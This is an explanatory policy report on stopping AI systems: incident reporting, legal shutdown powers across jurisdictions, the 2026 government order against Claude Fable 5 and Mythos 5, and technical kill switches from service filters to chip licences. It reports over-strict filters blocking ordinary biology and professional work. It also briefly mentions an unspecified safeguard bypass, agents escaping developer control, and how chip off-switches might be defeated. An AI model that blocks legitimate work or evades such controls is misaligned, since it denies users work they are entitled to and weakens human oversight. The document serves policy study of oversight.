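To test whether press reports would be enough to assign the phases, Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with the collisions that companies must report to California's DMV. The database listed 75 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2014 and early 2025. Over the 85 months covered by both sources, the two series were only weakly correlated (0.123). When the researchers assigned phases to each series separately, the results agreed in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. The database had no incidents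 in 54% of the months, while the DMV data included at least one collision in every month.

The comparison makes the press look a little worse than it is, because companies must report even minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. The Cruise case also shows that compulsory reports can be wrong. Still, an authority that relied on the news would often have misjudged what was happening on the roads. The DMV also collects the number of miles driven, which let the researchers calculate incidents per mile. That rate seemed to fall while the number of incidents stayed flat, though the fall was too small to rule out chance.

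Abraham and colleagues then applied the method to deepfakes (fake images, audio or video of real people), which nobody has to report. They estimated how widely people used the tools by counting how many users of the software site GitHub had marked eight deepfake programs as favourites. After adjusting for this and for public attention, they found that the risk had risen in March 2022, about a year before the number of incidents surged, and had stayed high for 43 months. The result held when they varied their assumptions, but GitHub favourites are a crude measure of how many people make deepfakes.

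The paper concludes that experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one source among several. It also emphasizes that a diagnosis helps only if somebody can act on it. Regulators could deal with a few robotaxi companies, but no company could recall deepfake software that thousands of anonymous people had already copied.

### Signs that a hub is failing

A hub is failing if urgent reports wait behind hundreds of harmless ones. Two analysts who each read twenty reports a day will read only about 8,800 in a working year. Officials can track how long a serious report waits before someone reads it, and how often a report leads to a question, a warning or an inspection. If almost no reports do, the threshold for reporting is probably too low.

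Summaries can reduce the volume of reports, but they can also hide a pattern. For years the FDA let some manufacturers report familiar device problems in summaries that were not in its public database. *Kaiser Health News* revealed in 2019 that the database had 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions with surgical staplers for 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunctions had gone into the summaries. Surgeons who checked the database would have thought the staplers much more reliable than they were. If AI companies report near misses as totals, the authority should publish the totals by type of failure.

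An authority should also worry if it learns of a growing share of incidents from the press. Suppose it learns of 40 reportable incidents one year, four of them from the press, and 60 the next, 18 of them from the press. The share has risen from 10% to 30%, so companies are either hiding incidents or misreading the rules. Officials should ask the companies behind those 18 incidents why they didn't report them.

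Regulators should keep a separate list of incidents that made the news but that the law didn't cover. The Hugging Face break-in would be on California's list. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake to settle for a narrower law. If the list grows, the legislature needs to broaden the law's definition of an incident, because higher fines won't produce reports that companies have no duty to send.

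## Who may order an AI system stopped

An office that receives a prompt and complete incident report may still be unable to halt the system. California's and New York's laws give their offices no power to interrupt a model, and Perez points out that neither law tells the office what to do with a warning of imminent danger. If a developer told California that an agent had escaped its control, injured four people and was still running, officials could call the police, alert other agencies and urge the developer to act quickly, but nothing in SB 53 would let them order the developer to switch the agent off.

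In the EU, the bodies that receive incident reports can also force AI off the market. National market surveillance authorities have this power over AI systems, and the Commission has it over general-purpose models. Few other governments have written such powers into their AI laws.

### Powers already in force

Seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey have binding stopping requirements: the EU AI Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts, Vietnam's AI law and a Californian law on labelling AI content. Perez left out laws on activities that merely use AI, such as vehicle codes, so the survey understates what regulators can do in some sectors. For example, California used its ordinary permit rules to suspend Cruise's driverless cars. The table shows the orders that public authorities can give under the AI laws now in force.

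| Law | Who may order | What must happen first | What the order can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National market surveillance authority | The authority finds that a system presents a risk | Make the operator fix, withdraw or recall it; if the operator doesn't, prohibit or restrict it |
| EU AI Act, Article 82 | The same | A high-risk system follows the rules but is still dangerous | Make the operator remove the danger |
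| EU AI Act, Article 83 | The same | Formal failures persist, such as missing documents | Restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The Commission considers it necessary | Restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model |
| Vietnam, Law on AI, Article 12 | The responsible state agency | A serious incident | Suspend or recall the system, or have it reassessed |
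| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | Emergency shutdown |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI, Article 40 | Minister of Science and ICT | An investigation finds a breach of the Act | End or correct the breach |
| China, generative AI measures, Article 21 | Regulators | The provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious | Suspend the service |
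| China, human-like AI measures, Article 30 | Regulators | The same | Stop the service |

The EU powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, but Articles 82 and 83 concern only high-risk systems and will cover few cases until December 2027. Under Article 79, the authority sets the operator a deadline of at most 15 working days and must act itself if the operator misses it. When the EU finds such a national measure justified, every other member state has to restrict the system too. A three-week wait may be tolerable when a program ranks job applicants unfairly, but it is far too long when an agent is emptying bank accounts, and Article 79 has no provision for stopping a system within the hour.

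Article 14 of the AI Act provides for a button that stops a system immediately, but only the overseer whom the deployer assigns may press it. No authority may press it or order the overseer to do so. An authority can stop a running system only indirectly, by ordering a recall, which the Act defines to include "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system.

A deployer must also suspend its own use if it has reason to think that following the provider's instructions creates a risk. Deployers will often struggle to judge this, since the provider wrote the instructions and they cannot inspect the model. An order to stop a system may also go to a company that cannot carry it out. If a recruitment agency puts its own name on another firm's high-risk screening program, the agency becomes the provider in law, even if the other firm still runs the software.

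For the most capable models, the Commission's power under Article 93 matters more. The Act lets the Commission "request" that a company withdraw a model, but a company that ignores the request risks the same fine as one that fails to report a serious incident. The Code of Practice also commits its signatories to withdraw a model if they themselves judge its risks unacceptable.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is the clearest about who must do what. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and tell the authority. The state agency can also require a suspension or recall without waiting to see whether they act. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, the authority can act before any incident if it decides that they risk serious harm, but only during a transition period of 12 to 18 months.

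Korea's 2020 act comes closest to an emergency power, though a loose one. Any agency head may ask for a shutdown, and the company must comply unless it has "good cause" to refuse. But the minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company without one would presumably have good cause. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to stop breaking the rules, but only after an investigation.

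The Chinese measures grew out of controls on online content. Providers must stop generating illegal material when they find it, and regulators can suspend the service of a provider that won't correct itself. Rules for chatbots that imitate people, in force since July 2026, also require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records. None of the other six instruments links record-keeping to a stop.

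California's labelling law has the narrowest stop provision of the seven. If a licensee alters an image generator so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made, the company that licensed it out must revoke that licence within 96 hours, but the generator keeps running for everyone else.

### What has stopped AI systems so far

Perez's study of the AI Incident Database also shows that public authorities have rarely halted a harmful system. Perez used 80 of the database's 1,480 incidents to develop the coding rules, and Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex coded the rest. The models first judged whether AI was central to the harm and excluded 187 incidents where it was not. For the others, they recorded what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop had been feasible.

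In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, there was no stop. The rules did not count a withdrawal as a stop if it came after the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall knocked into a small child and went back to its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez counts the case as one without a stop.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Example |
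|---|---|---|
| The company withdrew it | 76 | Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after racist posts |
| A government agency ordered it | 58 | California suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing in 2021 |
| A court ordered it | 41 | A Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 | |
| A built-in cut-off worked | 32 | A Cruise taxi that had pulled away from a police officer in 2022 |

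Institutions therefore account for 209 of the 241 stops, and built-in cut-offs for the other 32. But more than half of the 209 were private decisions. Courts and agencies together stopped a system in 99 incidents, or 8% of all incidents.

Perez also looked at why nothing had stopped the other 972. He found no case in which a stop was impossible in principle. In 340 cases somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. In 506 nobody had the legal authority to stop it. One example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Critics documented its errors and racial skew for years, but no institution had the job of suspending it. In the remaining 126 cases, someone would first have had to build the technology to stop the system.

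The legal share was 83% to 92% for informational, economic and societal harms, but only 20% for physical harms and 5 of 35 cases for agents and other autonomous systems. Often there was no means of halting such a system, even for an official with full power to do so.

These figures are less reliable than they look. Claude and Codex agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60%. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since "no stop" was usually the right answer. Corrected for chance, their agreement scores were 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Perez settled disagreements with rules fixed beforehand and judged the hard cases personally. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed five of the answers.

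Much of the legal total depends on one rule. Perez decided in advance to count deepfakes and similar content on platforms as legal gaps, because platforms mainly lacked a duty to take them down. Claude's explanations cite that rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. If all 331 were counted as technical gaps instead, because no filter reliably catches such content, the legal share would fall from 80% to 28%. The finding about physical harm and agents depends much less on this rule, though the number of agents is small.

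### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The most important government order so far to halt access to an AI model came under a law that does not mention AI. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Its filters sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies, under a programme run with the government.

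Three days later the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it also cut off American customers and the defenders the programme was meant to help.

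The government had not published the directive. According to Anthropic, it was an export-control order that cited national-security powers without specifying which. A presidential order on AI, signed a week earlier, could not have authorized it, because that order expressly does not create any mandatory approval of new models. Export controls were also an odd fit for the danger. The government was concerned that someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards, which an American could have used as easily as a foreigner. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the order would still have left the method open to US citizens in the United States.

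Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do comparable things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government also had a reasonable point, because the method worked, the model was powerful enough that Anthropic itself had restricted it, and waiting for harm would have defeated the purpose of the safeguards. Outsiders can't settle which side was right, because the government disclosed no specific finding.

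The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos on 26 June, and on 1 July, 19 days after the order, Anthropic released Fable again worldwide. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method. The government sensibly tied the return of access to a repair, but no published rule set out beforehand what Anthropic would need to prove.

OpenAI had a similar experience that month, but with a government request instead of an order. It first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, then opened the model to everyone in July after the administration approved. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, saw this as a practice of government approval for new models. In August, five Democratic senators complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press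 Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Other governments also reacted. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the Secretary of State asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a US "kill switch" over the world's technology.

### What Congress might allow

Several proposals in Congress would give the government an explicit power to stop a model. None is law.

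| Proposal | Who decides | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | Bill, in committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" in the July version | Bill, under revision |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Before the release of any advanced model | Bill |
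| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | When a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Private draft |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* would first require the Secretary to write rules, within 90 days, to make sure that companies can stop their models. The rules could include milder measures than a shutdown, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The Secretary would have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers who can shut down their agents will release them faster and win customers.

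The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering a company to act, and the order would have to be proportionate. The company would then preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would check by audit or inspection. If the company asked for reconsideration within its 48 hours, the Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would have 60 days to go to court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. A company with a good case could therefore wait a week for the department's answer and much longer for the court's decision.

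After a hearing, a company could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. At the $20 million maximum, a company at the bill's revenue threshold of $500 million would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose 0.1% of it a day, and might choose to pay while it fought the order in court.

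The bill's main weakness is that the Secretary may give an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill mentions "credible risk" only in the clause about the milder measures that companies might have to be able to take. If it had been law in June, it might not have authorised the order against Fable 5, because nobody had pointed to a covered incident. It also sets no end date for an order and no condition for restarting a system. The bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants to pass it before the present Congress ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

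The FRONTIER Act would let officials act earlier. The July version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets the threshold at a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the plan.

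*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares that revision with the two newer proposals. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before each release, effectively making the administration's current practice law. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast a model's abilities grow. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs describing this power as "targeted" at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". *Senate AI bill would let Washington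 block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have also discussed a power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would override state AI laws.

By contrast, Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, would let the Commerce Department stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale set in the FRONTIER Act, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer. No other federal agency could suspend a model, so an order like June's would have been unlawful.

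According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or independent evaluators. The judge would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model running. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's language on state laws. In late November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a further plan that includes government authority to block unsafe models (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

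### An official's order or a judge's

Aviation offers the best argument for letting officials act without a court. In March 2019, the US aviation regulator grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in the country within days of the model's second crash in a matter of months, on preliminary evidence and before any finding of cause. China had grounded the model two days earlier. A judge who required proof that the design was at fault would have left the aircraft flying. Officials can also act on secret intelligence, which is awkward to put before a court, and they don't have to wait for somebody to sue. A mistaken order against a hosted model is also fairly easy to undo, because the company still has the weights and can restore access quickly.

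The grounding was also better designed than anything in the AI bills. It ended only when each aircraft had received specified repairs, so the manufacturer knew what it had to do.

The argument for requiring a judge is that officials may misuse the power to stop an AI system if nobody checks them. In June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes and published no finding, so neither the company nor its customers could test the reasons. An administration could use the same power against a company it dislikes, or obtain favours by threatening to use it. A judge would have to hear both sides and give reasons. Anthropic's proposal is also less unusual than its critics suggest. Under US workplace-safety law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the workplace and can only warn people and recommend that the government go to court.

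Judges make mistakes too, and governments can sometimes get around their orders. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban because the government had treated every rig as equally dangerous. The government replaced it with an equivalent ban, and an appeals court held that this did not violate the first court's order. Meanwhile, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

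An official can reasonably order a shutdown on weaker evidence if a judge will review the order sooner. As a rough example, suppose an official can halt a suspect model three days sooner than a judge, a dangerous model would do $1 billion of damage in those three days, and a shutdown costs the company and its users $20 million a day. If a judge reviews the official's order after three days and lifts it when it is wrong, the order is worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 6%. If a mistaken order lasts 19 days, as long as Fable was off the market, the chance has to be above about 29%.

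There is a case for letting officials order a stop first and having a judge review the order soon afterwards. The US Clean Air Act works roughly this way. The environmental regulator normally goes to court to stop an imminent danger, but when that is not practicable it can issue its own order, which lasts up to 60 days. For AI, Perez proposes that each order should name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary, and state who may certify that the system is fit to resume. Officials could also give these orders to cloud companies and others whose equipment an agent needs. An AI law should probably limit orders to days, since a model can lose its customers in much less than 60 days. With those changes, the *AI Kill Switch Act* could safely drop its requirement that an incident has already occurred.

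None of these laws or proposals would make a halt automatic. The *AI Kill Switch Act* and the stopping provisions in all seven laws now in force depend on someone noticing a problem and acting on it. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the SAFE AI and FRONTIER proposals leave the decision to the Commerce Secretary, and Anthropic's draft adds a judge. The MONITOR Act comes closest to an automatic stop, because a model without a licence stays unreleased even if no official acts. Once a licensed model is running, someone still has to decide to halt it.

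## How automatic shutdown works and how it fails

AI companies already run automatic stops voluntarily. Most block one answer, freeze one account or withdraw one permission while the rest of the service keeps running. Perez counted few built-in cut-offs, but a database of harms would miss most cases where a cut-off prevented the harm.

### The parts of an automatic stop

Besides its trigger, an automatic stop needs a sensor to take the measurement and an actuator (a device or program) to carry out the stop. Its designers must also choose a safe state and a restart condition. In the hotel group's payment rule, the sensor is the payment counter and the actuator is the program that closes the bank connection. A sensible safe state would let the agent keep ordering food while clerks pay the invoices by hand. The restart condition might be that a manager has phoned the suppliers and checked their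 bank details.

Any of these parts can be wrong while the others work. In the Cruise crash, for example, the taxi's brakes worked, but its software treated the roadside as the safe place to stop. Restart conditions are easy to neglect. A system that restarts by itself after ten minutes will trip again if the fault is still there, and if only one engineer can restart it, other staff will soon look for a way to bypass the trigger.

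Engineers can build a stop into the service that customers use, the cloud computers that run it, or the chips inside those computers.

| Layer | What sets off the stop | What stops | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | A filter flags a request or an answer | That answer; a weaker model may reply instead | In use |
| Service | An account or agent passes a limit on spending, speed or access | The account, or the agent's use of a tool | In use |
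| Cloud | A customer passes a spending limit | The customer's rented computers | In use |
| Cloud | Software detects a forbidden kind of computing | The customer's rented computers | Proposal |
| Chip | A signed licence runs out | The chip, or most of its speed | Proposal |
| Chip | A guard processor detects a broken rule or tampering | The chip, perhaps for good | Proposal |

### Filters and limits in the service

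Smaller AI systems called classifiers check every request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, along with the files, web pages and stored notes that the models read, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. If a classifier flags something, such as a request to write malware, the system normally reruns the request on a weaker model, tells the user, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The flagged text is still in the conversation after the switch, so a classifier may flag it again unless the user edits it.

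Switching to a weaker model is a good safe state for most people, because they still get an answer. Companies that build software on Fable have to set up this fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a success code and a note that the model stopped. A program that checks only for error codes could mistake the refusal for a completed request.

Anthropic deliberately set the filters to catch even requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. At launch, it expected them to trip in less than 5% of sessions on average. They blocked almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about lab results. An August update cut the biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), though the filter still blocks professional work in fields such as virology. A few weeks earlier,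 Anthropic had made the cybersecurity filter stricter. The new classifier, trained after the government's June order, stops the reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, outside testers reported that they could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because these filters refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker model. Anthropic also hid one safeguard, on frontier model development, from the people it affected. After criticism, it made the safeguard visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". A hidden filter's mistakes are hard to correct because users who don't know it has tripped can't report them.

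Limits on accounts and agents are simpler because the sensor only has to count. A provider can suspend an account after repeated flagged requests, and a company can cap what its agent may spend in a day. The program that holds the bank password should enforce the cap, not the model. Some business customers now ask for such powers in their contracts. A lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* explains that companies can't simply shut off an AI that runs on the vendor's machines.

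### Cutting off computing in the cloud

Companies that rent out computing power can stop a customer's AI whatever model it uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of controlling AI through hardware by how close they are to practical use. Suspending a customer's account is already widespread, but usually a person decides to do it. The common automatic version is a spending limit. For example, Microsoft's Azure disables a trial customer's services when the free credit runs out. Such a limit would stop an agent that had begun renting hundreds of machines, but not an agent doing something dangerous on a single cheap machine.

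A cloud company could in theory cut off customers automatically when their computing looked like forbidden AI training. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. A company that checked 10,000 jobs at that accuracy would misjudge about 500. Nobody has systematically tested the method against customers who disguise their work. A customer who loses access can also move to another provider or buy machines.

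The technology for cutting off whole data centres is much closer to ready than chip-level mechanisms. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) identified no technological obstacle to restrictions at data centres, but gave chip-level mechanisms its lowest rating because nobody had built a working prototype.

### Chips that need permission

Suppose smugglers have moved a rack of AI chips into a shielded building with no internet connection. Nobody can send those chips a signal to turn off. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission, much as a train brakes when the driver lets go of the dead man's handle. The design puts thousands of small circuits called security blocks in each chip, and each block works as follows:

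1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero and will not do its share of the chip's work.
2. The block generates a nonce, a long random number that it uses only once.
3. The chip's owner sends the nonce to whoever grants permission.
4. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key, a secret code that nobody else should have.
5. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired into the chip, and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
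6. Every operation that the block performs reduces the allowance by one.
7. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops. It might control addition or the routing of data, so the chip's calculations fail.

Because each licence fits only one nonce, the owner can't reuse an old licence. An attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret, since the public key can check licences but not create them. Someone who wanted to run the chip without a licence would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that each block would need 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or only 0.5% of the transistors in Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip.

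The length of the licence determines how quickly a shutdown takes effect. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't halt a data centre. If the authority issued enough for three days at full speed and then refused to renew, a dangerous program could run for up to three more days. At half speed it could run for up to six, because the allowance counts operations, not hours. This is fast enough for stolen chips or a training run that takes months, but not for an emergency that lasts an hour.

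Petrie's earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), put the licence check in the chip's built-in software, which would be quicker to introduce but easier to defeat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences as temporary passwords that allow a set amount of computing, after which the chip stops or slows down. Ansari mentions a version from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), governments or an international body could halt large training runs by refusing to renew licences.

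FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), a more ambitious design, places a second processor in a sealed case with the AI chip, where it can inspect everything that goes in and out and enforce detailed rules, such as a limit on total training. If somebody tries to open the case, the processor can destroy the chip's secrets or blow tiny fuses that permanently disable it. Ansari points out that one sealed processor is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but that an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole system. Nobody has published how much the constant inspection would slow the chip.

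All of these designs are proposals. Ansari cites an estimate that chip-level metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, the metering would become common between mid-2032 and early 2035.

Current policy focuses on locating chips. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that some overseas cloud companies must use its tool for verifying where their chips are, which already covers more than 100,000 processors (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). The proposed Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*), but it would not let anyone switch a chip off. By early December, congressional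 leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

Representative Bill Foster told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted to stop improperly licensed chips from starting up. He now plans to introduce a bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026)).

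Another proposal avoids triggers. In an October 2026 working paper, more than two dozen researchers suggested that manufacturers stop making today's AI chips for perhaps ten years and instead make chips that can run existing models but can't practically train new ones. Two of them explain in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that manufacturers could also make the chips run only approved models. This approach has no sensor that could trip by mistake, but reversing the decision would require new hardware.

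### Stock exchanges and Knight Capital

American stock exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically, after the crash of October 1987. All share trading now pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, pauses again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The breakers tripped only once before 2020, in 1997, when the thresholds were different. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, they tripped four times in eight trading days.

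A working group of exchanges and trading firms studied those four halts and concluded that they had calmed the market without doing harm. Its members ran or used the system, so they were not neutral judges. Prices can't show whether the halts helped either, because nobody can know how the index would have moved without them. On 18 March it kept falling after the pause, to almost 10% below the previous close, and then recovered to finish about 5% down. Better evidence comes from the Flash Crash of 2010, when a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the main share-index futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to climb.

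People may change their behaviour when they know a trigger is near. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen and colleagues modelled traders who expect a halt. Some sell early because they fear being unable to sell later, which pushes prices towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. It seems to have been severe in China in January 2016, when the country introduced a 15-minute pause at a fall of 5% and a full stop at 7%. On the breaker's fourth day, the market paused within a quarter of an hour of opening, reopened, and hit the 7% limit almost at once. The regulator suspended the system that evening. The two thresholds were probably too close together, which gave anyone still holding shares after the pause a strong reason to sell quickly.

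AI licences could have a similar problem. If a licence expires on a fixed date and the developer expects to be refused a new one, it will run its chips as hard as possible until then. Petrie's design avoids this by counting operations instead of time, so running faster only uses up the allowance sooner.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, shows what can happen when no mechanism enforces a limit. On 1 August 2012 it was using new trading software that a technician had installed on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held old code, which a reused setting switched back on. While handling 212 customer orders, that server sent millions of its own to the market and built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. Staff tried to fix this by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which made them malfunction too. After about 45 minutes Knight had lost more than $460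 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The firm also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not connected it to the system that sent the orders. At that morning's average pace, the trades passed the limit in less than a second.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, which took effect in 2011, requires brokers to automatically block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like mistakes, before they reach an exchange. The Commission fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. AI lawmakers could copy the way the rule sets limits. Every broker must have them, but it chooses the numbers, reviews them regularly, and has its chief executive certify the controls every year. A legislature could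 similarly require limits on what AI agents may spend without knowing the right figure for a hotel group or a bank. But a firm can set its limit too high or, like Knight, fail to connect it to an automatic control.

### How often a trigger is wrong

Even a very accurate sensor will produce mostly false trips if the danger is rare enough. Suppose a system checks for danger once a minute and gives a false alarm in one check out of a million. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so it will have about 0.53 false trips a year, or roughly one every two years. Suppose also that real emergencies occur once in ten years on average and the sensor catches 90% of them, which makes 0.09 real trips a year. Of all trips, 0.09 out of 0.62 are real, or about one in seven.

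| Assumptions | False trips a year | Real trips a year | Share of trips that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.53 | 0.09 | 15% |
| One check a second | 31.5 | 0.09 | 0.3% |
| A false alarm in one of ten million checks | 0.05 | 0.09 | 63% |
| Two real emergencies a year | 0.53 | 1.8 | 77% |
| 99% of emergencies caught | 0.53 | 0.10 | 16% |

Reducing false alarms changes the result far more than catching more emergencies, which has little effect. Checking more often raises the cost of false trips unless the sensor also becomes more accurate. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut false trips from 0.53 a year to 0.05 if one false alarm in ten lasts until the next check. It would also delay every real stop by a minute, which at Knight would have cost about $10 million.

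In the starting case, a trigger that is wrong six times out of seven is still worth having if the average real trip prevents more than about six times the damage that a false one causes. With a check every second, that ratio has to be about 350. Designers can therefore gain as much from reducing the harm of a false trip as from improving the sensor. Suppose Fable's filters tripped in 40,000 of a million sessions and 95 of those were dangerous. Fewer than one trip in 400 would be real, but most of the false trips would only give the user a somewhat weaker answer.

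Published error rates for monitors can be misleading because they come from places where trouble is common. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. About 11.0% of the incidents that automatic monitors raised in generative AI services were false alarms, against 3.8% in other cloud services. An 11% share would be excellent for a shutdown trigger, but these monitors watch for failed requests and slow servers, which happen all the time. If the same monitors watched for something that happens once in ten years, far more of their alarms would be false.

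The calculation also assumes that systems trip independently. If 1,000 installations like the one above received the same faulty update, they could all trip at once, and each customer's backup supplier would stop too. Even when trips are independent, operators of those 1,000 installations would see about 12 a week, about ten of them false, and might well learn to restart without checking the cause.

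### What the sensors miss

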